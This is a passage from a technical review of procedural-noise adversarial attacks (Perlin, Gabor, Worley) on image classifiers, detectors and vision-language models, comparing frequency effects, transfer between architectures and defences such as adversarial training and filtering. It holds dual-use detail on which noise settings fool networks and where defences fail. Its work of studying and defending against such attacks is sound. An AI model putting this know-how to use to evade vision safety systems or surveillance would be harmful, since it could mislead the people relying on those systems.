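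Shao and colleagues also compared networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual system, some of which resist attacks better than ordinary networks. For more robust networks, a larger share of the perturbation's power tended to be between 28 and 56 cycles (a rank correlation of 0.98) or below 3.5 cycles (0.87), and a smaller share between 56 and 112 cycles (−0.81) or between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67). Sensitivity evidently doesn't shift steadily from high to low frequencies as robustness increases.

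When they trained networks to rely on the band from 28 to 56 cycles, however, robustness didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Training for low frequencies brought only modest gains. They conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a side effect of whatever makes the networks robust. By the same reasoning, knowing which frequency disturbs a network most doesn't explain why that frequency has this effect.

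Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, gradually restored the frequencies of attacked images, starting with the lowest. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40% as more of the object became visible, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation returned. Middle and high frequencies caused the damage to these networks, while low and middle frequencies already harmed transformers.

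*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted gradient-based attacks on vision-language models to either low or high frequencies at ε = 8. On 400 samples, both measures of success differed by no more than 4 percentage points between the two versions. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), an image generator's decoder shapes the perturbations, which are concentrated very close to zero frequency and still transfer well between architectures. Low-frequency attacks clearly can work when an algorithm has optimised them, but random procedural patterns are not optimised in this way.

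The best recent support for calling the effective patterns low-frequency comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). They divided 1,000 ImageNet photographs into small blocks, typically 8 by 8 pixels, and added noise to one frequency component of the blocks at a time. On ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet, the noise generally did less damage at higher frequencies, though the decline was uneven.

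But their lowest component gives every block its own random brightness, which produces a mosaic of hard-edged squares rather than a smooth pattern. With 8-pixel blocks on a 224-pixel image, most of its energy is spread over frequencies up to about 28 cycles per image, so the "low" frequencies in this experiment include many that Yin and colleagues' ordinary network was already sensitive to.

Liu and colleagues also report that a network's sensitivity to each frequency follows how much of that frequency clean photographs contain, which likewise declines from low to high. Grey Perlin and Gabor patterns change the brightness channel, where the correlation was 0.81 on the transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. Their data therefore give little reason to expect the coarsest grey patterns to be the most effective against an ordinary convolutional network.

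### What remains of the label

The words "low", "middle" and "high" have no fixed boundaries in this literature. *FACL-Attack* (2024), for example, puts the boundaries for a 224-pixel image at 7 and 112. If these numbers are cycles, only diagonal waves can be high-frequency at all. Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels get different labels depending on the study:

| Source | Low (cycles) | Middle (cycles) | High (cycles) | Stripes with 45 cycles |
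|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, high-pass test | below 30 on both axes | – | all others | high |
| Shao and colleagues | below 3.5 | 28 to 56 | 56 to 112 | middle |
| *FACL-Attack* | below 7 | 7 to 112 | above 112 | middle |

The effective patterns are low-frequency compared with random speckle. Most of the energy in speckle lies above 56 cycles, while many effective Gabor patterns have their stripes below that. But the label is misleading if the comparison is with photographs, whose strength is concentrated at the frequencies to which ordinary networks are least sensitive. The Gabor correlation of 0.90 and the CIFAR-10 heat maps give the label more support for adversarially trained networks.

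An easy, direct test would be to split strong Perlin and Gabor patterns into spatial-frequency bands, rescale the bands to the same root-mean-square strength and measure the evasion rate of each. Comparing hard-edged and smooth versions of the same stripes would also show how much the edges contribute.

How visible a pattern is at a given ε depends on its spacing and on the size at which people view the image. Co and colleagues observe that low-frequency patterns tend to be more visible than high-frequency ones of the same norm, and Zhang and colleagues found their high-pass perturbation much less visible than the unfiltered one. But *SRAP* (2026), which adds protective perturbations to photographs of faces, reports that fine-grained patterns can remain visible even when the pixel changes are small. A coarse pattern and a fine one at ε = 16 may therefore fool a classifier equally often while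 a person notices only one of them. Co and colleagues suggest using frequency as an additional constraint, which would make such comparisons fairer.

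## Do different architectures share the same sensitivity?

The procedural patterns that are strongest against one convolutional network are mostly the strongest against others too. The photographs those patterns affect vary more between networks, and some networks resist all of the patterns much better than others. There appears to be no published test of Perlin or Gabor attack patterns on vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another instead of sliding small filters across it.

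### The same patterns on several networks

In the main experiment by Co and colleagues, the Perlin pattern with the highest evasion rate on Inception v3 was strong on the other ordinarily trained networks too (all in %):

| Network | Clean error | Evasion rate | Correctly classified images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4 | 86.7 | at least 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 77.4 | at least 69.5 |
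| Inception v3 | 22.3 | 73.2 | at least 65.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1 | 58.2 | at least 47.7 |

The networks that make more mistakes on clean images are also more sensitive. But clean error doesn't explain the differences, since correcting for it widens the gap between the first network and the last from 28.5 to 33.5 points.

Across all the patterns, the evasion rates on any two networks have a correlation of at least 0.80, so a straight-line prediction from one network's rates accounts for at least 64% of the variance in the other's. The adversarially trained network's rates correlate well with those of the other networks for Gabor noise, but somewhat less well for Perlin noise.

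The workshop study by Co and colleagues shows what this agreement is worth to an attacker. They took the ten Gabor patterns that changed the most predictions on VGG-19 and looked up the results of the same ten on two other networks, at ε = 12:

| Network | Fooling ratio of the ten patterns (%) | Gain over that network's median pattern (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 69.7 to 71.4 | 14.2 to 15.9 |
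| ResNet-50 | 50.7 to 53.4 | 3.9 to 6.6 |
| Inception v3 | 37.9 to 39.4 | 3.0 to 4.5 |

All ten patterns are in the top quarter on every network. But an attacker who picks a pattern on VGG-19 and uses it on Inception v3 does only 3 to 4.5 points better than with a typical random draw. Most of the success on Inception v3 comes from using Gabor noise rather than from the choice of pattern.

The gains are small partly because results vary less on the other two networks. Results for the middle half of the patterns span 12.2 points on VGG-19, 5.8 on ResNet-50 and 4.1 on Inception v3. The ten patterns gain about 1.2 to 1.3 times this range on VGG-19 and 0.7 to 1.1 times on the others. This is roughly what one would expect given the correlations of 0.74 or more that the workshop study reports between networks.

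### Which photographs fail

For each photograph, Co and colleagues also calculated the share of noise patterns under which a network mislabeled it, and compared these shares between networks. The Inception models agree fairly well with each other, with correlations of at least 0.79. Correlations for pairs that include VGG-19 or ResNet-50 range from 0.56 to 0.81.

Some of this agreement probably comes from clean errors rather than the noise. The calculation includes photographs that a network misclassifies even without noise, and these usually look highly sensitive. Suppose two networks misclassify the same quarter of the photographs under every pattern and respond independently on the rest, where 40% of patterns succeed on average, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across photographs. The correlation would be 0.42. Real networks share only some of their clean errors, so this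 example overstates the effect, but the lower end of the published range isn't far above 0.42. Repeating the calculation on only the photographs that both networks classify correctly without noise would remove the effect.

### What the correlations leave open

A correlation between evasion rates also depends on how varied the patterns are. For example, suppose half the patterns in a set are weak, averaging 30% on each of two networks, and half are strong, averaging 50%. Within each half, the rates on each network have a standard deviation of 5 points and are uncorrelated between the networks. The variance between the halves is 100 and the variance within them is 25, so the overall correlation is 100 / 125 = 0.80, entirely because the strong patterns have a higher average rate than the weak ones on both networks.

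This is a concern for Gabor noise, because its evasion rates in the main experiment formed a high group and a low group, most visibly on the Inception ResNet v2 networks. The workshop study used a much narrower range of stripe widths and still found strong correlations, which suggests that the agreement goes beyond separating effective patterns from ineffective ones.

The same noise patterns can also disrupt two networks that are most sensitive to different frequencies. If one network were most sensitive at 40 cycles per image and the other at 60, a Perlin pattern with a broad mix of frequencies would disrupt both. Measuring a Fourier heat map for each network, one wave at a time, would reveal the difference.

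Input size complicates the comparison between architectures. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 take images 224 pixels wide, and the Inception models take images 299 pixels wide. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels make 28 cycles across the smaller image and about 37 across the larger. A filter's response depends on the period in pixels, but the size of the stripes relative to the objects in the photograph depends on the number of cycles per image. An experimenter comparing networks with different input sizes can hold either the period or the number of cycles constant, but not both.

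Nor do the correlations identify a cause. Co and colleagues think the attacks transfer because the networks share a training set, similar learning algorithms and components such as convolutional layers. That is plausible, but every classifier in their test has all three, so the results can't say which one matters. Separating them would take networks that differ in one respect at a time:

| Networks to compare | If convolution is the cause | If the training images are the cause |
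|---|---|---|
| With and without convolution, same images | different profiles | similar profiles |
| Same convolutional design, very different images | similar profiles | different profiles |
| Same design and images, different training method | similar profiles | similar profiles |
| Same in everything except the random starting weights | similar profiles | similar profiles |

A difference in the third comparison would point to the training method. The fourth is the baseline for the others, because even two copies of one network never agree perfectly. A correlation of 0.80 between different designs is stronger evidence of shared sensitivity if two copies reach only 0.85 than if they reach 0.99. All the networks should have the same input size and similar accuracy on clean images. Tsuzuku and Sato's perceptron control is an early version of the first comparison, on small images only.

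### Two less sensitive networks

When Yan and colleagues tested Simplex and Worley noise, one network on each dataset was noticeably less sensitive than the others. On ImageNet it was the NAS network, whose layout came from an automated search.

Clean error can't fully explain the NAS network's lower evasion rates. The Worley pattern with 100 points has an evasion rate of 41.8% on that network, even counting images the network misclassified without the noise. On Inception v3, the same pattern changes the result for at least 53% of the images that were classified correctly without it. Yan and colleagues take the result as support for automated design. But a searched network differs from a hand-designed one in many ways, and one example isn't enough to establish that the search was responsible.

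SENet was the least sensitive network on CIFAR-10, with evasion rates of 17% to 22%, compared with 29% to 39% for the other three. Its attention mechanism averages each feature channel over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen or weaken channels. Yan and colleagues remark that the result may fit "some guess" that attention helps robustness, but they didn't test the idea. The mechanism might weaken channels that respond strongly to a repeating pattern, but it could just as easily strengthen them. Training the same network with and without the attention blocks would test whether attention helps. The result would be weak evidence about transformers, whose attention works between image patches rather than channels.

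### Clouds and fog on aerial photographs

Attacks on aerial and satellite images test Perlin noise on networks trained on different photographs. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) blends Perlin clouds into images of places such as harbours and car parks. An evolutionary search adjusts about 50 numbers that set the noise's gradients, the mix of coarse and fine layers, and the thickness of the cloud. The search uses only the classifier's output probabilities and is limited to 3,000 queries per image.

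The attack fooled eight convolutional networks on an average of 90.7% of correctly classified images from the UC Merced dataset and 94.7% from NWPU-RESISC45. All eight were vulnerable, but they ranked differently than on ImageNet, where VGG-19 was much more sensitive than Inception v3. On UC Merced, the clouds fooled Inception v3 on 94.8% of images and VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, on only 87.1%. The ranking evidently depends on the images and the kind of pattern as well as on the architecture.

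These clouds can replace up to 65% of a pixel's value, which makes them much stronger than a perturbation with ε = 16. The search also tunes them separately for each image. The networks started from pretrained weights, so the images used in pretraining may still influence them, even though the experiment changes the images used in the final training.

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, used Perlin noise as the starting point for artificial fog. They adjusted the fog using gradients from three networks and tested the foggy images on five others. On NWPU-RESISC45, these transfer attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time on average and more than 74% of the time on every network. On UC Merced, the average was 51.6%.

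They attribute the transfer to coarse, fog-like structures that disturb features shared by many architectures. Their settings suggest that the Perlin pattern itself plays a smaller part. If $C$ is the fog mask and $x$ the photograph, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacked image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = 0.6\,(0.8\,C+0.2)+0.4\,x = 0.48\,C+0.4\,x+0.12$$

The attack makes 20 gradient steps of at most 1/255 each, which can change the final image by no more than 20 × 0.48 = 9.6 levels out of 255. Yet fog without these steps left most networks with over 90% of their usual accuracy, so the steps must cause most of the loss in accuracy, helped by the fog reducing the photograph's contrast to 40%. The result is good evidence that optimised perturbations inside fog transfer between convolutional networks, but poor evidence that random Perlin noise does.

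### Object detectors

The YOLO v3 detector has to draw a box around each object as well as name it, and a detection counts only if the box overlaps the true one well enough. Co and colleagues tested their patterns on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects, again at ε = 16. 75% of the Perlin patterns at least halved the detector's mean average precision, but they don't say whether the baseline was the clean score or the 0.34 under random noise. If it was the latter, those patterns left the detector at 0.17 or below.

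The errors depended on the object. For people, who make up most of the targets, recall (the share of real objects found) fell sharply, while precision (the share of detections that are correct) rose slightly. With people, the detector's main error was missing them, which Co and colleagues point out matters for surveillance and self-driving cars. For zebras, both measures fell, so the detector also reported zebras that weren't there, perhaps because the bands in the noise look like stripes. Detection of backpacks, books and toasters improved, though the test contained few of them.

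This result shows that the sensitivity extends to object detection, but it doesn't separate possible causes such as convolution and ImageNet training, because YOLO v3 is convolutional and its training usually starts from a network already trained on ImageNet.

YOLOv5, a newer detector in the same family, is also sensitive to Perlin noise. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, one Perlin pattern lowered its mean average precision on 999 photographs of vehicles from 0.289 to 0.164. Under the more lenient overlap rule used for YOLO v3, precision fell from 0.486 to 0.278. Both are drops of 43%, smaller than the halving that most Perlin patterns caused on YOLO v3, even though this pattern had a much larger budget. The study tried only one pattern on a narrower set of objects, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that YOLOv5 is sturdier. It also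 had no random-noise baseline, and random noise this strong might have lowered precision considerably too.

### Transformers and multimodal models

Transformers may also react to stripes because of how they process the image at first. The standard design cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and multiplies every patch by the same weights. This step is a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels look identical in every patch, so they change the first-layer output in the same way across the whole image. Experiments are needed to show how the later layers respond to that change.

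Most experiments have used other kinds of image corruption. A survey by Yan and Yin (2025), *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, lists Perlin, Simplex and Worley noise among the classical attacks. Tests of multimodal models, which take both images and text, tend to follow ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption at five strengths. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts that scheme. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) uses three kinds of random pixel noise, two kinds of blur, pixelation, elastic distortion and changes of contrast. None of these produces the bands or stripes of an attack pattern. Some corruption benchmarks do include Perlin noise, but no separate scores on it appear to be available for models from 2025 or 2026.

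The closest evidence on universal patterns comes from the evolutionary search in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*. Its accuracy figures work out to the perturbation making ResNet-50 misclassify at least 59% of the images it had classified correctly, and the transformer ViT-B/16 at least 28%. A universal pattern can therefore disturb a transformer too. The search adjusted every pixel, so a pattern from a four-parameter formula might do much worse.

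*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found that transformers also tended to withstand the ordinary corruptions in ImageNet-C better than convolutional networks of similar clean accuracy. The advantage was larger for snow and zoom blur than for random noise. But these results may not predict how the architectures compare on Perlin or Gabor noise, since the sensitivity of VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to random noise was a misleading guide to their sensitivity to Gabor noise.

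A 2025 study bears more directly on frequency. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) filtered photographs and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. These are some of the results, where 1 would mean no loss:

| Network | Type | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 0.80 | 0.74 |
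| Swin-L | transformer | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 0.24 | 0.69 |

Removing high frequencies affects the networks almost equally, but removing low frequencies affects the transformers more. If transformers are also more sensitive to added low-frequency patterns, broad Gabor stripes might work better on them than fine Perlin bands. This is uncertain, because a network can rely on a frequency without being easily disturbed by noise at that frequency. The small transformer also differs more from the large ones than the best transformer does from ConvNeXt-L, so size and training seem to matter at least as much as the type of network.

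CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and many multimodal systems use them to process images. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) added wrinkle-like distortions to photographs and tested four CLIP models, all with transformer image encoders. The most effective distortions lowered their accuracy by 32 to 54 percentage points. Structured patterns can therefore greatly reduce such models' accuracy, but wrinkles aren't comparable with noise under a fixed pixel budget. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta and found them generally not robust to everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes.

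Fog is the ImageNet-C corruption most like Perlin noise, because the benchmark generates it with a procedural fractal. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested captioning models that pass an image encoder's output to a language model. With two adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders, performance fell by more than half on corruptions that included fog. But fog also lowers contrast, so the fractal pattern may have contributed little to the drop.

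Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) come closest to a black-box frequency attack on multimodal models in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*. They altered selected frequencies in photographs, using only the models' written answers to choose among the alterations. Changes at middle frequencies made the captions of Qwen and BLIP models shorter and less informative, and changes at high frequencies affected whether the models classified an image as real or computer-generated. Each alteration was specific to one image, so these experiments show that the models are sensitive to frequency content, but not that any single pattern works on most images. Adding the original 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns to the same photographs would test that directly, using only the models' answers.

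## Do adversarial training, filtering or noise training remove the sensitivity?

Adversarial training can remove almost all of a network's sensitivity to fixed procedural patterns, but it makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. It works best when the training attacks are strong and computed on the network itself. Training on Perlin noise protects well against Perlin noise, while filters have helped much less on ImageNet. Each defence changes something different about the network or its input, so the results also provide evidence about why the noise works.

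### Training on gradient-based attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. In ensemble adversarial training, some of the attacks come from other, fixed networks. Co and colleagues compared the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 with a version fine-tuned in this way. Both misclassify 20.1% of clean images. These are their evasion rates at ε = 16, in %:

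| Attack | Ordinary training | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 1,000 Perlin patterns | 87.0 | 79.4 |
| Any of 1,000 Gabor patterns | 81.1 | 72.7 |
| One strong Perlin pattern | 58.2 | 45.9 |

The first two rows make the defence look weaker than it is, because the attacker gets 1,000 attempts at each image. After correction for errors on clean images, the single pattern makes the ordinary network misclassify at least 47.7% of the images it would otherwise get right. For the adversarially trained network the figure is at least 32.3%, about a third lower. However, this pattern was the strongest on an ordinarily trained network, and another might be more effective against the adversarially trained one.

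Wide bands remained a particular weakness, which fits Co and colleagues' suspicion that the attacks used in training were mostly fine-grained. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which used Perlin noise to guide a black-box attack, supports this by observing that most existing attacks produced high-frequency perturbations and that the best defences were designed to filter these out.

Tests by Yan and colleagues show that training on gradient-based attacks can do much better. They applied fixed patterns with a budget of about 12 to ready-made defences for ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in %, with Gaussian noise as a fairly harmless baseline:

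| Defence | Gaussian noise | Gabor | Perlin | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception v3) | 78.0 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 32.3 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 74.1 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 55.9 |
| Feature denoising | 64.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 75.1 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 31.9 |

The feature-denoising network loses at most 1.2 points of accuracy under any of these patterns. It has blocks that smooth its internal features, but its designers also trained it on strong attacks computed on the network itself, so either the blocks or the training could explain the small loss. Under Gaussian noise, its accuracy is 14 points lower than the undefended network's.

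Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that adversarial training is enough to remove the sensitivity. A network trained on projected gradient descent attacks, which take many small gradient steps, was 87.2% accurate under Gaussian noise and 85.2% to 86.2% accurate under the procedural patterns. The accuracy of an undefended ResNet-56 fell from 91.8% to as low as 47.9%.

These networks still use convolution, which is further evidence that the sensitivity depends on what the filters learn. The results also show that training on gradient-based attacks can protect against procedural noise, possibly because attacks computed on the network itself change as it learns. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations for an adversarially trained network are mostly low-frequency, so this training may gradually expose the network to coarser patterns. Attacks computed on fixed, ordinarily trained networks would remain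 fine-grained.

Random resizing and padding gives no protection against Perlin or Gabor noise, because the stripes fool the classifier wherever they fall in the image. This defence can disrupt a perturbation that has to line up with details of one photograph.

These accuracies can be compared only with others from the same test. Inception v3 was about 73% accurate under Simplex noise here, but evasion rates were about 50% at the same budget in the same group's attack experiment, so the two set-ups must have differed in some way.

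### Filters before the network

A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. Co and colleagues retrained Inception v3 with this filter applied to its input, then tested it with 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns at perturbation budgets (ε) of 4, 8, 12 and 16. The filter lowered the mean and median evasion rates by 13.2 to 16.9 percentage points for Perlin noise and by 7.2 to 10.8 points for Gabor noise. At ε = 16, this would leave a median evasion rate of 41% to 45% for Perlin noise and 38% to 42% for Gabor noise.

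Co and colleagues think the patterns partly survive filtering because they alternate between their lowest and highest values. On a plain background, a 3-by-3 median filter leaves straight, hard-edged stripes unchanged if they are at least two pixels wide, because most pixels in the window belong to the same stripe as the center pixel. It changes only narrower stripes and sharp bends. The larger drop for Perlin noise suggests that fine bands account for part of its advantage over Gabor noise.

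Yan and colleagues found that Gaussian, median and bilateral filters did not help on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, the bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness to smooth faint noise but keep strong edges, raised VGG-19's accuracy under the two Worley patterns from 71.4% and 68.7% to about 86%. A denoising autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs a cleaner image, raised it to 86.9% and 87.3%.

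Yan and colleagues suggest that networks with many classes are inherently more vulnerable. But Co and colleagues' filter helped on ImageNet, with the same 1,000 classes, after they retrained the network. Yan and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet and trained their own for CIFAR-10, which may explain much of the difference between their results on the two datasets.

The scale of the noise also differed. Their Simplex patterns had a step of 40 pixels on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a wave of period $T$ by

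$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}$$

A Gaussian filter with $\sigma=1$ pixel keeps 99% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 40 pixels, but only 29% if the wave repeats every 4. A small filter can therefore remove most of the CIFAR-10 noise but very little of the ImageNet noise. Comparing the filters at equal noise scales, with and without retraining, would separate the effects of noise scale and retraining from the effect of the number of classes.

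In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, denoising images with an autoencoder barely improved the accuracy of the detector YOLOv5 under Perlin noise. Mean average precision rose from 0.164 to 0.170, which recovered about 5% of the loss. It rose from 0.278 to 0.308 under a lenient overlap rule, recovering 14% of the loss, but fell from 0.168 to 0.160 under a strict one. The paper attributes that drop to lost detail.

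The autoencoder was trained to reproduce clean images and never saw a noisy image paired with a clean one, so its training did little to encourage noise removal. Its internal representation is also large enough to copy the noise, with 1,280,000 numbers for an image of 480,000. The result is therefore better evidence about this small autoencoder than about denoising in general.

### Training on the noise itself

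In *Perlin Noise Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs with random Perlin noise. Accuracy stayed below 60% when they trained from scratch, so they fine-tuned a pretrained network. After two passes through the data, it classified 71.0% of clean images and 67.6% of noisy ones correctly. In a separate comparison, the training raised accuracy under Perlin noise from 34.9% to 59.5%.

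The choice of which layers to fine-tune made a large difference. When Tang and colleagues retrained only the top layer, accuracy on noisy images reached just 46% to 48%. This would be expected if the noise disrupts features in earlier layers, since a new top layer can't restore information those layers have lost. It also supports Co and colleagues' concern about transfer learning. The evidence is limited, because accuracy on clean images was also only 46% to 53% after top-layer training.

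The protection against Perlin noise didn't extend to strong gradient-based attacks. Projected gradient descent reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, the same as before fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned an Inception v3 network that already had ensemble adversarial training. They report that its accuracy under Perlin noise rose from 20.6% to 73.6%, with almost no loss of resistance to gradient-based attacks. The 20.6% figure is doubtful because it is exactly the accuracy implied by Co and colleagues' 79.4% evasion rate, which came from a different network and up to 1,000 attempts per image. It also matches Tang and colleagues' own result for tuned noise on EfficientNet-B0. If it came from either of these, the real improvement could be much smaller.

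### From one noise family to another

Tang and colleagues leave open whether their method would work against other kinds of procedural noise. A standard approximation, which they use as a starting point, gives some idea of what to expect. Let $J$ be the Jacobian matrix, this time for the network's outputs instead of a hidden layer. For small noise $\xi$ with an average of zero, and leaving out a curvature term, training with squared error adds a penalty of

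$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\xi\|_2^2=\sum_k S(k)\,\|Jw_k\|_2^2$$

Here $w_k$ is a wave of unit strength and $S(k)$ is the noise's average power at that wave. The equality holds for noise with the same statistics everywhere in the image. Training reduces the network's sensitivity mainly to the waves that the noise contains. In this approximation, training on Perlin noise would protect against Gabor noise to the extent that their spectra overlap. But the noise in these attacks isn't small, and Tang and colleagues point out that higher-order terms matter in that case.

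Even within the Perlin family, training on one group of patterns might not protect against another. Tang and colleagues searched for effective Perlin settings and found separate groups, which produce quite different patterns. Noise with a grid period of 2.5 pixels most often led to the label "doormat", while noise with a period of 60 pixels most often led to "brain coral".

If $S(k)$ is the same for every wave, the penalty becomes proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty of this kind directly, without any noise. Co and colleagues suggested it as a defence that wouldn't depend on a particular attack. The argument for it against universal perturbations is straightforward. For any pattern $v$ and images $x_j$,

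$$\sum_j\|J(x_j)\,v\|_2^2\ \le\ \|v\|_2^2\,\sum_j\|J(x_j)\|_F^2$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Making the right-hand side small limits what any single pattern can do, whichever formula or algorithm produced it. The bound covers only the linear part of the response, so it is weaker evidence for large budgets such as ε = 16 than for small ones.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well defences carry over to a Gabor attack. Their attack uses gradients to adjust the noise's parameters, such as the direction of the stripes, for each image and for a chosen wrong label. It is much stronger than a random draw. They score a network $M$ by its accuracy at six noise strengths, relative to the best accuracy $B$ that training on the same attack achieved:

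$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy}(M,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}B(\varepsilon_k)}$$

A score of 100 would mean that the defence works as well as training on Gabor noise itself. These are the Gabor scores for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.9 |
| Gaussian noise on small patches of the image | 5.2 |
| Stylised images | 8.1 |
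| AugMix (random mixtures of simple image edits) | 11.1 |

Training with patches of Gaussian noise gave almost no protection, so training on one kind of noise doesn't necessarily help against another. Training on stylised images helped only slightly, which is further evidence that texture bias isn't the main cause of the sensitivity, though a weaker attack might have shown a larger benefit.

Adversarial training transferred better. Kang and colleagues found that training on attacks with a limited ℓ2 norm substantially improved resistance to Gabor noise. The average score over six attacks not used in training, including Gabor, rose from 14.0 to 50.7, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.7% to 76.8%.

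Raising the budget of the ℓ∞ attacks used in training from 4 to 32 increased the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the six-attack average from 42.3 to 31.8. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks gave an average of 50.9, hardly better than training on ℓ2 attacks alone. Training on gradient-based attacks therefore reduces some of the weakness that procedural noise exploits, but it can also make a model too specialised to the attacks it was trained on.

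### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the idea that a universal perturbation lets a few features dominate the prediction. They convert the activations of a hidden layer into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Four equally active units give an entropy of 1.39. If one unit has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. In a deep layer of ResNet-50, the entropy was about 7.1 for clean images, and a targeted universal perturbation lowered it to 5.6.

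The defence slightly changes clean images to lower this entropy, then fine-tunes the network to label both the original and changed images correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data and no universal perturbations. Across seven networks, it reduced the success rate of targeted perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8% and clean accuracy by about 2 points.

Sun and colleagues didn't test procedural noise, but it is untargeted, and the defence was weaker against untargeted perturbations. It reduced the average fooling ratio of untargeted computed perturbations from 90.7% to 30.0%, but the ratio on VGG-19 was still 55.9%. Entropy didn't clearly separate clean from perturbed images on that network. This fits the earlier evidence that untargeted patterns often cause misclassification without making one wrong label dominant.

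Another of their experiments casts doubt on the entropy explanation even for targeted attacks. They computed perturbations that were also required to keep the entropy high. One perturbation left the entropy at 7.07, almost the same as for clean images, and still succeeded on 75.9% of images, compared with 76.4% without the entropy requirement. A universal perturbation therefore doesn't need low entropy to work. The repaired network also resisted these perturbations, so the fine-tuning must do more than correct low entropy.

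### Attackers who adapt

A defence may stop existing patterns but fail against an attacker who designs new ones for the defended network. With procedural noise, that attacker could simply tune the four parameters again. The studies differ widely in how far they tested this:

| Defence | Attack adapted to the defended network? |
|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training (Co and colleagues) | partly: 1,000 random patterns per image, but no tuning |
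| Median filter | no: random patterns only |
| Defences tested by Yan and colleagues | no: fixed noise settings |
| Perlin training | yes, with gradient-based attacks, which reduced accuracy to 0% |
| Defences tested by Kang and colleagues | yes: 200 gradient steps for each image |
| Democratic Training | yes, with new targeted perturbations |
| Autoencoder for YOLOv5 | no |

Yan and colleagues found near-complete protection, but they tested only patterns chosen without regard to the defence. Co and colleagues' results on their adversarially trained network suggest that a search favouring wide bands might find stronger patterns.

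Sun and colleagues computed new targeted perturbations on six networks repaired with Democratic Training. These succeeded on 23.6% of images on average, and on 40.9% for the most vulnerable network. The perturbations that kept entropy high were a weaker test, because Sun and colleagues computed them on the original network. Causing any error, the aim of procedural noise attacks, would be easier than forcing a particular label, but they didn't compute new untargeted perturbations for the repaired networks.
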